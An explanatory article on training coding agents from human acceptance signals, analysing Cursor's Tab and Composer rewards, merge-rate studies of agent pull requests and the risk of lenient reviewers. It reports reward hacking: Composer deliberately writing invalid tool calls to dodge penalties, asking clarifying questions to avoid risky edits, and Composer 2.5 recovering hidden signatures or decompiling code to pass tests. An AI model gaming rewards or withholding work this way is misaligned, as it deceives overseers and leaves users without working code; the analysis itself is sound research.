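# Training coding agents on merge acceptance when reviewers grow lenient

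## What does it mean to train a coding agent on acceptance?

A coding agent is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, edits the files of a software project and runs commands to check the result. A large language model chooses each step. People then keep or delete the agent's edits, approve a proposed change or send it back, and add it to the project or close it. Training on acceptance means turning those decisions into a number and adjusting the model to increase it. This is an inexpensive way to teach a model what working programmers want, but the result depends on how carefully those programmers check the work.

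### One change, from request to repair

Suppose an online shop lets its staff export each month's orders to a spreadsheet, and the export leaves out the last day of the month. A developer describes the fault in an issue, an entry in the project's list of things to fix, and hands it to an agent. On GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site, the developer can do this by assigning the issue to GitHub's own agent, Copilot. This assignment is the first decision to leave a record. According to GitHub, Copilot then starts work, opens a pull request and asks that developer for a review.

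The agent works on a branch, a separate line of the project's history where unfinished changes don't affect the main code. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a temporary environment in which Copilot can read the code, edit it and run the tests, saving its work in dated steps called commits. A developer who uses an assistant inside their own editor instead accepts or deletes suggestions one at a time. GitHub warns that decisions made there are "untracked and lost to time unless committed". The project's history doesn't record them, but the company that makes the assistant may still log every one.

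When the agent finishes, it opens a pull request (PR), a proposed change to the codebase that people review before anyone merges it (adds it to the main code). According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, each PR's page contains the discussion, commits, automated check results and changed lines.

Automated tests usually run next, and a project can require them to pass before a merge. However, according to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports "Success" and does not block the merge, even if the project requires that job.

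A person then reviews the pull request. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three decisions a reviewer can leave: comment, approve or request changes. In the shop's case, the reviewer might ask for a test that covers February, then approve once the agent adds one in a further commit. The developer who assigned the issue to Copilot cannot give that approval, for the same reason that authors cannot approve their own pull requests. But GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* also says that owners and administrators can merge without any approving review. A merge therefore proves only that somebody let the change in, possibly without anybody having read it.

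Three weeks after the merge, the accounts department finds that orders placed exactly at midnight now appear in two months' exports. Someone can revert the change, which creates a new pull request, as GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* explains. Or someone can write an ordinary bug fix, which may not mention the change that caused the bug. Either way, the evidence of the fault arrives late and is recorded outside the original pull request, so anyone who wants to learn from it has to connect the two.

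An acceptance signal is any record that a person took the agent's work, such as a kept suggestion, an approving review or a merge. Many such records exist. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests made by five coding agents up to August 1, 2025. For 33,596 of them, from better-known projects, it also includes reviews, comments, commits and event timelines. This smaller set has 28,875 reviews, so at least 4,721 of its pull requests have none, and a training system that relied on reviews alone could not learn from them.

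### How a decision can train a model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing actions, and here an action is an edit. The reward is the number that training tries to raise. After each batch of actions, an update changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that fix its behavior. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the general shape of the update:

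Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, s for the situation (the request and the existing code) and a for the edit. πθ(a | s) is the probability that the model makes edit a in situation s. The term with ∇ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the edit more likely, and Ψ is a score for how well the edit turned out. Training makes similar edits more likely when Ψ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

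That formula has no term for correctness. If Ψ comes only from acceptance, everything the agent learns about good code from this training comes from reviewers' decisions to accept or reject it.

The method also works best with on-policy data, which come from the version of the model being updated. Old samples no longer qualify once an update changes the model, so the developer has to keep showing reviewers new output and collecting their decisions. The model therefore learns from reviewers as they are now, including any habits they have picked up since training began.

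Developers put up with this because users accept and reject suggestions as they work, so nobody has to pay for labels. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain contrast this with the static datasets and paid labelers that most other providers use. Their model, which suggests edits in the code editor Cursor, handled over 400 million requests a day.

The decisions also come from real work. Coding models are mostly trained in simulated environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues observe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it. Under a policy that took effect on April 24, 2026, GitHub trains its models on the interactions of individual Copilot users who have not opted out, including "outputs accepted or modified by you". As evidence that real interactions improve its models, the company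 cites an earlier round of training on data from Microsoft employees, after which acceptance rates rose in several programming languages. GitHub therefore uses acceptance both as part of the training data and as the measure of whether the training worked.

Lastly, people notice problems that tests miss. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a trial in which four maintainers, the people responsible for a project, reviewed 296 agent-written changes to three open-source projects without knowing who had written them. About half of the changes that passed the automated tests would not have been merged, even after METR corrected for inconsistency among the maintainers. Some were verbose or ignored the project's standards, while others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond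 to feedback, so the figure is weak evidence of what current agents can do, but it shows how much a test suite can leave out. AI companies want to train for qualities that tests miss. OpenAI (2025), for example, used reinforcement learning on codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent, to bring its code close to "human style and PR preferences", but did not describe the data it used.

### Learning from merged examples is a different practice

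Developers can also collect pull requests that people wrote and merged long ago and train a model to produce similar changes, which has little to do with judging an agent. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) began with 16.4 million pull requests from GitHub. They removed those that were never merged, came from bots or touched no real source code, and after further filtering they trained on about 2 million. The model learns to reproduce each edit from the problem and the surrounding code, and the merge decision only helps to choose the examples.

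This remains true when the training method is reinforcement learning. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) gave a model an issue and the relevant files, had it write a fix, and compared the text of that fix with the one the project had merged. The reward was a similarity score between 0 and 1, or −1 if the output had the wrong format. A correct fix scores badly under this method if it looks different from the merged one. But no reviewer looked at what the model wrote, so the model cannot raise its reward by finding out what a reviewer tends to overlook.

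The two practices differ in whose work the reviewer judged. In training on decisions, a person judges the model's own edit, the model changes in response, and a person then judges what the changed model writes. In training on merged examples, the collection stays the same while the model trains. Careless reviewers may have let faulty code into it, but they were not reacting to this model. A developer who trains an agent on its own merged pull requests is training on decisions, even if the data is labeled "merged examples", because reviewers chose which of the agent's outputs it would learn from. A filter that removes bot accounts will miss agent-written code that people submitted under their own names.

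### Correct code and accepted code

Code is correct if it does what the request asked for and breaks nothing else, and it is accepted if a person keeps or merges it. Passing the tests differs from both. Tests can miss errors, as the shop's could because they covered the end of February but not midnight. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in a pull request can also be too strict to serve as a general standard, because their authors wrote them to check one particular change.

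Reviewers sometimes accept faulty code, as the shop's reviewer did, and reject correct code, often for reasons unrelated to whether it works. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Ehsani and colleagues, who read rejected agent pull requests by hand. Most were rejected because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or their builds or tests failed. An abandoned or duplicate change may still be sound. METR showed maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. They worked without the projects' automated checks, and some refusals were surely matters of taste, but a reward based on their decisions would have penalized a good deal of usable code.

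A small invented example gives these errors their names. An agent submits 100 changes, of which 60 are correct and 40 are faulty.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Faulty | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The true acceptance rate, a1, is the share of correct changes that the reviewer accepts, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The false acceptance rate, a0, is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer accepts, here 8 of 40, or 20%. The overall acceptance rate is 62%, and about 13% of accepted changes (8 of 62) are faulty.

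A project's own records contain only the bottom row. To fill in the other two rows, someone has to find out which changes were really correct, which takes a lot of work. Acceptance rates are therefore much easier to get than measurements of a0.

Leniency means a rise in a0, the share of faulty changes a reviewer approves. A rise in approvals alone does not show leniency. Reviewer drift is the broader term for any change over time in how the same reviewer would judge the same code, including a move toward strictness. METR listed this kind of shift as a limitation of its own study, since open-source standards may change as agents write and review more code. Reviewer drift causes label drift in training data, where the label "merged" stays the same but its meaning changes. If a reviewer's a0 climbs from 20% in January to 55% in June, a January merge passed a check that stopped 80% of faulty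 changes, while a June merge passed one that stopped only 45%.

### Three reasons why approvals may rise

Suppose the reviewer in the example later approves 76 changes in 100 instead of 62. At least three different things could have happened.

| | Correct / faulty submitted | Correct / faulty accepted | a1 | a0 | Faulty share of accepted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 / 40 | 54 / 8 | 90% | 20% | 13% |
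| Better code | 80 / 20 | 72 / 4 | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| Justified trust | 75 / 25 | 69 / 7 | 92% | 28% | 9% |
| Weaker checking | 60 / 40 | 54 / 22 | 90% | 55% | 29% |

With better code, the reviewer behaves exactly as before and simply has more good changes to approve.

In the opposite case, the reviewer checks less carefully because they are tired, busy or used to saying yes. The agent has not improved, but the reviewer accepts 14 more faulty changes.

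Justified trust is harder to classify. Reviewers combine a partial check of the code with what they know about its author, so when an agent's record improves, they can reasonably approve a larger share of its changes after the same check. This applies to both good and faulty changes. In the example, the acceptance rate for faulty changes (a0) rises from 20% to 28%, which is leniency by definition, yet fewer faulty changes reach the codebase than at the start (7 against 8). Each faulty change is still more likely to earn a reward than before.

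All three can happen at once, and the approval count is 76 in each case. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that approvals of agent code rose among repeat reviewers, but states that it had no direct measure of whether the code had improved.

The worry about training on acceptance starts from the last row of the table. If reviewers check less carefully, faulty changes earn the reward more often. Each update makes rewarded behavior more likely, so the model may shift toward code that gets through review because it looks tidy, passes the visible tests and raises no questions, whether or not it works. This would be reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, and it could happen without anyone intending it. The acceptance rate would keep rising, which would look like success to the people running the training.

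## How do accepted and rejected edits become a reward?

Most companies that train on their users' decisions don't publish their scoring rules. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has published the fullest accounts. They cover Tab, the model that suggests edits as a programmer types, and Composer, a model that carries out whole tasks. These accounts were published before SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and before the product was renamed Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

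### Cursor Tab and the 25% threshold

Tab displays a suggestion in the editor, and the user either presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing. A reward of 1 for an acceptance and 0 for everything else would not penalize the model for suggesting something at every keystroke, even though unwanted suggestions break people's concentration. Even a perfect model should sometimes suggest nothing, because the file doesn't always show what the programmer is about to do.

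Jackson and colleagues therefore put a cost on rejection. In their simplified version, the model earns +0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing nothing earns 0, so a suggestion is worth showing only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The designer can set the threshold at t by giving a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

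As in the general update rule, the reward does not depend on correctness. A faulty suggestion that users accept 30% of the time is worth showing, while a correct one that they accept 20% of the time is not. If users become more lenient, more of the faulty suggestions will be worth showing.

Developers can also apply a threshold outside the model, using a filter that decides whether to show a suggestion. Jackson and colleagues recount that Parth Thakkar found such a filter in GitHub Copilot in 2022. It combined 11 facts about the situation, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, into a score, and Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. This kind of filter doesn't change the suggestions themselves. Cursor wanted the model to stop producing bad suggestions, so it used a policy gradient, the kind of update described in the previous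 section. Here the score Ψ is the reward, and the update is meant to raise the average reward over everything the current model does.

A toy case shows how this produces the 25% rule. Suppose the model has only one suggestion to offer and shows it with probability q, which a single parameter θ controls through q = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The average reward is q(p − 0.25), and its slope with respect to θ is:

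q(1 − q)(p − 0.25)

The first two factors are positive whenever q is between 0 and 1, so the update makes the model show the suggestion more often if p is above 25% and less often if p is below 25%. The method doesn't require an estimate of p, because the rewards from many accepts and rejects average out to the right value. The model must choose with some randomness, because if it never shows the suggestion, q and the slope are both 0 and it learns nothing.

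The data must be on-policy because the average covers only what the current model does. Cursor therefore has to release each version to users before it can calculate the next step, which took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025. At that pace, if a bug surfaced three weeks after the user pressed Tab, the model would already have been trained for at least 250 more steps.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an accept rate 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of use, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. Fewer unwanted suggestions help users concentrate, as Cursor intended, but they are not evidence that the accepted code was more often correct. Cursor did not report bugs, test results or how long the accepted code lasted.

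An accept rate can also rise without any improvement in the suggestions. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, an account of a rival product, explains that raising the confidence threshold for showing a suggestion leaves only infrequent, obvious ones, which users almost always accept.

### Composer and its five-hour cycle

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, so one keypress can't show what a user thought of its work. Most of its training happens without users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, which rewards correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice and adds further rewards for coding style and communication.

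Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor also trains Composer on the responses of real users. In each cycle, the editor records how people respond to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from these interactions, condenses them into rewards, and uses those to adjust all of the model's weights. It then runs tests on the new version, including CursorBench, whose tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. If the model has not become significantly worse, Cursor releases it behind Auto, the setting that chooses a model for the user. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

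This speed keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Training on data from older versions would be more likely to push a behavior past the point where it still raises the reward. Even fresh data are noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

Cursor has not published the formula that turns a user's response into Composer's reward. However, Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* how the company judges an agent's work when it tests changes to the software around the model. One measure, the Keep Rate, is the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed periods. Another uses a language model to check the user's next messages for signs of dissatisfaction. If the user pastes in an error report, the agent has probably failed. Cursor treats moving on to the next feature as strong evidence of success, although a user may also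 move on because they haven't noticed a bug.

Cursor checked the effect of real-time training on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but Jackson and colleagues give no starting values, sample sizes or margins of error. If the changes are relative, a persistence rate of 80% would have risen to about 82%. The trained version was also faster, and speed alone could explain some of the drop in complaints. An edit counts as persisting if nobody has removed it, so the first row includes any faulty edits that nobody had found by the time Cursor counted.

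### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Composer works by calling tools, such as a command to read a file, and it sometimes writes a call that the tool can't execute. At first Cursor discarded every example that contained an invalid call. A discarded example could not earn a negative reward, so Composer began to write invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered this. They fixed it by keeping the examples and counting them as failures.

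The other loophole was to ask clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalized for code it never wrote, so it started answering risky requests with questions. This was harder to spot because a question is often the right response to an ambiguous request. Cursor caught the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code. That rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not changed the reward to stabilize it.

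Tab's reward has the same property by design. Showing no suggestion earns 0, which is more than the expected reward for a suggestion with less than a 25% chance of acceptance. This does little harm in autocomplete because the programmer can keep typing, but someone who asks an agent for a change still needs it if the agent does nothing.

Both loopholes were in Cursor's scoring, and neither depended on a user mistaking bad code for good. They also left invalid calls and missing edits, which a company can count. But if users failed to notice faulty code, more edits would persist and fewer users would complain, the same changes that Cursor reported as an improvement in its A/B test.

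### Are real users harder to fool than benchmarks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time training, since a model can exploit any part of the live system, from data collection to the scoring rules. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, cheating raises the score, and nothing outside the benchmark exposes it. Real users are less forgiving because they have work to finish. If the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition, and each attempted hack reveals a flaw that developers can fix.

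This argument works well for faults that users notice. People soon tire of an agent that answers every request with a question, and they object to many problems that test authors didn't think to check for.

The "by definition" step assumes that the reward captures what users want, but it records only how they reacted to what they saw, so it doesn't work for faults they miss. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The online shop's midnight bug took three weeks to appear, so training on feedback from the first hour would have rewarded that change. Over many cycles, this kind of training discourages only the faults that users can see, and hidden faults may make up a growing share of those that remain.

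Simulated training also has more protection than the comparison suggests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes some tasks in which a feature was deleted from a working codebase and the model had to rebuild it, with the existing tests used to check the result. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another it decompiled a program to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. Cursor found these workarounds with monitoring tools, so it wasn't relying on the score alone. A developer can also fix a bad test and run it again, but can't do the same with a decision a busy user made days ago.

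Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. They may well be right about faults that show up when someone runs the finished program. But longer tasks usually produce more code to review, and the user may not read it all.

### What other developers have disclosed

GitHub optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says this could favor many short, simple suggestions. The company now also counts the characters that users accept and then keep. A newer model raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. GitHub trained that model with rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness, but does not specify how much those scores depended on users' decisions. An early version of the model padded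 its completions with comments, so GitHub penalized unnecessary ones.

For the Tab model in its Windsurf editor, Cognition instead held the frequency of suggestions constant and tried to increase the amount of code that users accept. The number of characters per prediction rose by an average of 54% at the same acceptance rate. Cognition used reinforcement learning but did not publish the reward. One early failure came from a preference for code that runs. When a user typed the first word of a new function, the model tried to return the file to a runnable state instead of continuing the function. In interviews, some users called a model too aggressive while others found the same model too timid, so Cognition let people choose how aggressive it should be. Whether a suggestion is accepted therefore depends partly on the user's taste.

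Cognition adjusted the training reward for SWE-check, a bug-finding agent, to fit people's behavior in internal trials, including how long they took to switch away from the agent after starting it. By 2024, Augment, another maker of coding assistants, was using developers' behavior in the editor to train its model. Dong (2024) reported in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* that this improved its completions as much as doubling the model's size and using ten times more fine-tuning data would have.

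Tencent's system, *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), uses the code that people end up with and needs no accept or reject button. When it makes a suggestion, it records the text before and after the cursor, then tracks the text between them. When the user goes to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system takes whatever is now between them as the right answer. A second language model trims this to a suitable length, and the completion model is trained to produce it. This provides more information than a rejection because it includes the code the model should have written. Acceptance rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

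Echo assumes that users correct whatever is wrong because they are responsible for the outcome. But the "final" code is whatever was there when the user left that part of the file, possibly minutes after the suggestion appeared and before anyone had run it. If the user overlooks a fault, Echo treats the faulty code as correct. The acceptance rate would not reveal this, since it depends on the same users' judgment.

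RLinf, an open-source project, has tried to reproduce Cursor's method. In its *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an editor plug-in reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection if the user does something else or lets 10 seconds pass. If a programmer checks a suggestion for 15 seconds before accepting it, the plug-in has already reported a rejection, so the rule favors code that people can approve at a glance. RLinf did not have enough real users to train on, so a language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above that of a model about twenty times its size. The experiment shows that the training software works, but it can't show how people would respond.

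Records of user behavior can also enter training without becoming a reward. Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. However, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes reinforcement learning on specially built problems, each with its own way of verifying a solution.

### Merges as a reward

No developer has publicly documented reinforcement learning that rewards an agent when its pull request is merged. Some may do it privately. OpenAI, for instance, trained codex-1 to match people's preferences in pull requests but did not describe the data.

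The closest published work is *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), which comes from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained critics, models that read a record of an agent's work and predict whether it succeeded. They split real conversations into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent finished. Only 6% of the segments had a label for whether the pull request was merged. Even those labels were crude, because every segment behind a merged pull request gets the same credit, although one pull request can draw on several conversations and the user may repair the agent's code before merging it.

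Wang and colleagues therefore added a second label, code survival, which is the fraction of a segment's code that remains in the final merged change. They measured each critic by how often it ranked a success above a failure, where guessing would score 0.5. The best critic trained on merges scored 0.64 at predicting merges, and the best one trained on survival scored 0.69 at predicting survival. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks, where success means passing tests, did no better than guessing, scoring 0.48 on merges and 0.45 on survival.

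The researchers suggest using critics as rewards for reinforcement learning, but in their own experiment they only fine-tuned a coding model to imitate 3,673 segments whose code had survived in full. This raised the number of problems the model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with tests, from 233 to 252. Fine-tuning on the same number of randomly chosen segments gave 231. The gain is modest, but because tests did the scoring, it is some evidence that people's choices carry information about correctness. The experiment was a single round of training on a fixed collection, and users did not accept or reject the fine-tuned model's output.

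## What does a merge rate say about whether code is correct?

A merge rate is the share of pull requests that people merge, and it depends on the reviewers as well as the code. If g is the share of changes that are correct, then:

merge rate = g · a1 + (1 − g) · a0

In AIDev, the dataset of agent pull requests described above, people merged about 77% of the changes that they either merged or closed without merging. If reviewers accept 90% of correct changes (a1) and 20% of faulty ones (a0), a 77% merge rate means that about 81% of the changes were correct. If they still accept 90% of correct changes but 55% of faulty ones, only about 63% were correct.

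The formula also assumes that somebody judged each change on whether it worked, which often didn't happen.

### The AIDev merge rates

Most published merge rates for coding agents come from AIDev's 33,596 pull requests with detailed records, from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports that 71.5% of these pull requests were merged, 21.6% were closed without a merge and 6.9% were still open. The 77% above excludes the open ones.

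OpenAI's Codex produced nearly two thirds of these pull requests, so the overall merge rate mostly reflects Codex's results. Without Codex, the rate falls from 71.5% to 51%. The table gives two rates for each agent. The first, from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026), is the share of all its pull requests that people merged. The second, from *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026), counts only closed pull requests that somebody other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, in projects with permissive licenses.

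| Agent | Pull requests | Merged, out of all | Merged, out of closed ones with outside comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 21,799 | 82.6% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 459 | 59.0% | 71.9% |
| Devin (Cognition) | 4,827 | 53.8% | 61.6% |
| Copilot (GitHub) | 4,970 | 43.0% | 68.0% |

The gap between the highest and lowest rates shrinks from 40 points to 16, and Copilot overtakes Devin. The code is the same in both columns, but the second leaves out 91% of Codex's pull requests and 56% of Copilot's.

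Claude Code's merge rate is higher still in another sample. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched 567 of its closed pull requests with human-written ones by the same developers in the same projects. People merged 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of the human-written ones. Claude Code's merge rate in 2025 was therefore 59%, 72% or 84%, depending on the sample.

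### Why the rates don't rank the agents by quality

Some kinds of work are easier to get merged than others. Ehsani and colleagues found that people merged 84% of documentation changes and 79% of changes to automated build and test settings, but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. An agent that mostly writes documentation will tend to have a higher merge rate than one that mostly fixes bugs. When Pinna and colleagues compared pairs of agents on the same kind of task, only 6 of 64 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Five of the six were on bug fixes, where Codex had a merge rate of 83.0% and Devin 45.6%.

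The mix of tasks doesn't explain the widest gap in the table, though, which is between Codex and Copilot. If Codex had Copilot's mix of tasks and kept its own merge rate for each kind, its overall rate would be about 83%, the same as its actual rate. Copilot may have had harder tasks within each category, but the two agents also differ in whose name goes on the pull request.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster, taken from a later version of AIDev. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the developer who gave them the task. That same developer merged 81% of the Codex changes that were merged, 95% of Cursor's and 84% of Claude Code's. Copilot and Devin use their own accounts, so someone else has to merge their changes, possibly the person who requested them. Developers don't merge everything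 they request, and they merged only 42% of Cursor's changes in this sample. But Codex's merge rate is largely a record of developers accepting work they had requested themselves.

The same pattern appears across AIDev. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that submitters themselves merged 77.5% of the agent pull requests that were merged, compared with 57.6% of the human ones.

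The clearest example comes from five projects where Qi and colleagues compared agents, almost always Devin, with human contributors. People merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the humans'. Among changes that a second person had approved, the rates were 95% and 96%. Agents got that approval less often, but human authors also merged many of their own changes without it. If we count only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for humans.

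In one of these projects, crewAI, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some results. A maintainer's account posted an AI-written review, nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it for inactivity eight days later. Four weeks after that, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. A reward based on merging would have scored the same edit as a failure the first time and a success the second.

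Projects also differ in how they treat agents. Qi and colleagues compared projects by the share of earlier agent pull requests they had merged. Projects that had merged at most 40% of them merged 33% of the new performance changes, while those that had merged more than 90% merged 84%. Some of those projects may have received better code before. But the researchers found no association between a merge and the kind of inefficiency the agent had tackled, the tests it included or the measurements it reported.

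Merge decisions still carry some information about the code. Merged changes tended to replace existing lines, while rejected ones tended to add new mechanisms, and this held within individual projects. The researchers gave a language model 40 pairs of changes, one merged and one rejected, with both changes in a pair from the same project and agent. Without being told the outcomes, it picked the merged change in 33 pairs. Some of these public pull requests may have been in its training data, and review had already improved some of the merged changes. The reasons it gave were mostly about readability, simplicity and modest claims, which are good qualities but don't show that the code works.

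### Rejections that say little about the code

Ehsani and colleagues read 600 rejected agent pull requests, apart from 38 that had disappeared, and gave each a main reason.

| Main reason | Share of the 600 |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human response | 38% |
| Duplicate of other work | 23% |
| Failed build or tests | 17% |
| Unwanted feature | 4% |
| Incorrect implementation | 3% |
| Incomplete implementation | 2% |

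Some of the rest were never meant to be merged, such as a pull request titled "testing DO NOT MERGE". Others were too large. One maintainer complained, "This is a LOT to review", and asked for smaller pull requests. Across the dataset, unmerged changes tended to be larger than merged ones.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi et al., 2026) covers only pull requests with at least one human comment, which excludes many of the abandoned ones. It attributes 35.7% of 353 rejections to a clear failure by the agent and 31.2% to workflow reasons, such as duplicates, inactivity or newer work that replaced the change. It found no reason for the remaining 33.1%. Clear failures made up 48% of Codex's rejections but only 24% of Devin's, so a rejection is stronger evidence of bad code for Codex than for Devin.

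Devin also closes its own pull requests if nobody responds for seven days. In the sample of performance changes, Qi and colleagues found 37 pull requests rejected this way, 26 of which had no human comments. A reward based on merging would penalize the agent for code that nobody had reviewed.

The 3% figure for incorrect implementations is probably too low, because a reviewer who sees a serious fault may close the pull request without explaining why. It therefore doesn't show that most rejected code is fine. Qi and colleagues also ran 23 rejected changes whose descriptions reported a measured improvement. Only 6 achieved at least half of the claimed gain, and 13 achieved none. The researchers had to construct the test workload themselves for 16 of the 23, so some of the changes might do better in normal use. Still, many of these rejections may have been right, even if nobody measured the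 changes first.

### Merges within minutes

Performance changes need careful checking because ordinary tests show whether a program gives the right answer, not whether it has become faster. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 324 performance pull requests by agents with 83 by humans. Among merged changes, the median time from opening to merge was just under two minutes (0.03 hours) for agents and 2.65 hours for humans. Agents less often gave any evidence that the change worked (45.7% against 63.6%), and people merged a somewhat smaller share of their changes (57% against 65%). The human changes came from more popular projects, which may review more slowly.

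A reviewer can read a short change in two minutes but can rarely measure its effect in that time. Qi and colleagues found 306 cases in which developers merged a performance change written by their own agent. They merged 209 of these changes within an hour, and 97% of those quick merges had no human comments. In one, the owner of the audio library wavesurfer.js merged a 19-line change by Codex after four minutes. The change was supposed to save the results of a calculation so the program could reuse them. It compared new audio with a saved copy but never saved the copy, so the program repeated the calculation every time for decoded audio.

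This also happens outside performance work. Among 364 merged pull requests of all kinds, Peralta and colleagues saw no sign of reviewer feedback or corrections in 79%. The same was true of 165 of the 167 merged pull requests from Codex and 11 of the 49 from Copilot.

Automation doesn't account for these merges. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that an automated account was recorded as the approver in only 0.24% of merged agent pull requests, and a human had already reviewed most of those. Comments are a less reliable sign of human attention. In crewAI, an AI system wrote reviews and posted them from a maintainer's account on 220 of 283 agent pull requests.

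Developers who use Codex or Claude Code may merge quickly because they have already checked the code. They can read the changes, run the program and ask for corrections before opening a pull request. Merge time is measured from when the pull request opens, so a merge two minutes later may follow an hour of checking. Watanabe and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They found that Claude Code's pull requests took a median of 1.23 hours to merge, compared with 1.04 hours for those the same developers had written themselves, a difference that was not statistically significant. These developers seem to have treated the agent's work much like their own.

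Whether such checking counts as review can reverse a study's conclusion. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report that 40.1% of agent pull requests were examined only by the developer who had used the agent. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agent code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

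The same researchers found that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human code. The 33,596 pull requests in AIDev end on August 1, 2025, so they come from a period when unreviewed merges were especially common. (This trend covers all reviewers together, and the next section looks at changes in the same reviewers over time.)

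The innocent explanation is plausible for many quick merges, but we can't confirm it from the timestamps, because checking done before the pull request opened usually leaves no record. Such checking is also weaker, because the person who wrote the request may overlook the same case that the code mishandles. In the online shop, a developer thinking only about the last day of the month could have tested the export thoroughly and still not thought of midnight.

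### Running the merged code

Running the code shows more directly whether a merged change works. Qi and colleagues took 30 merged performance changes, built each project with and without the change, and timed the same operation at three sizes. At the largest size, 18 of the changes achieved the claimed speedup, 3 helped less than claimed, and 9 made no significant difference or slowed the program down.

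The researchers then generated new tests for the changed lines and ran them on both versions. In 14 of the 30 cases, the change altered the program's behavior in a way its description didn't mention. In 10 of these, the new version failed or gave a different answer on inputs the function should have handled. One change replaced a slow search with a faster one that missed entries added in descending order, and the project later had to fix the error. Another affected a limit on how often each client may use a service, and let blocked clients back in once more than 1,024 were active.

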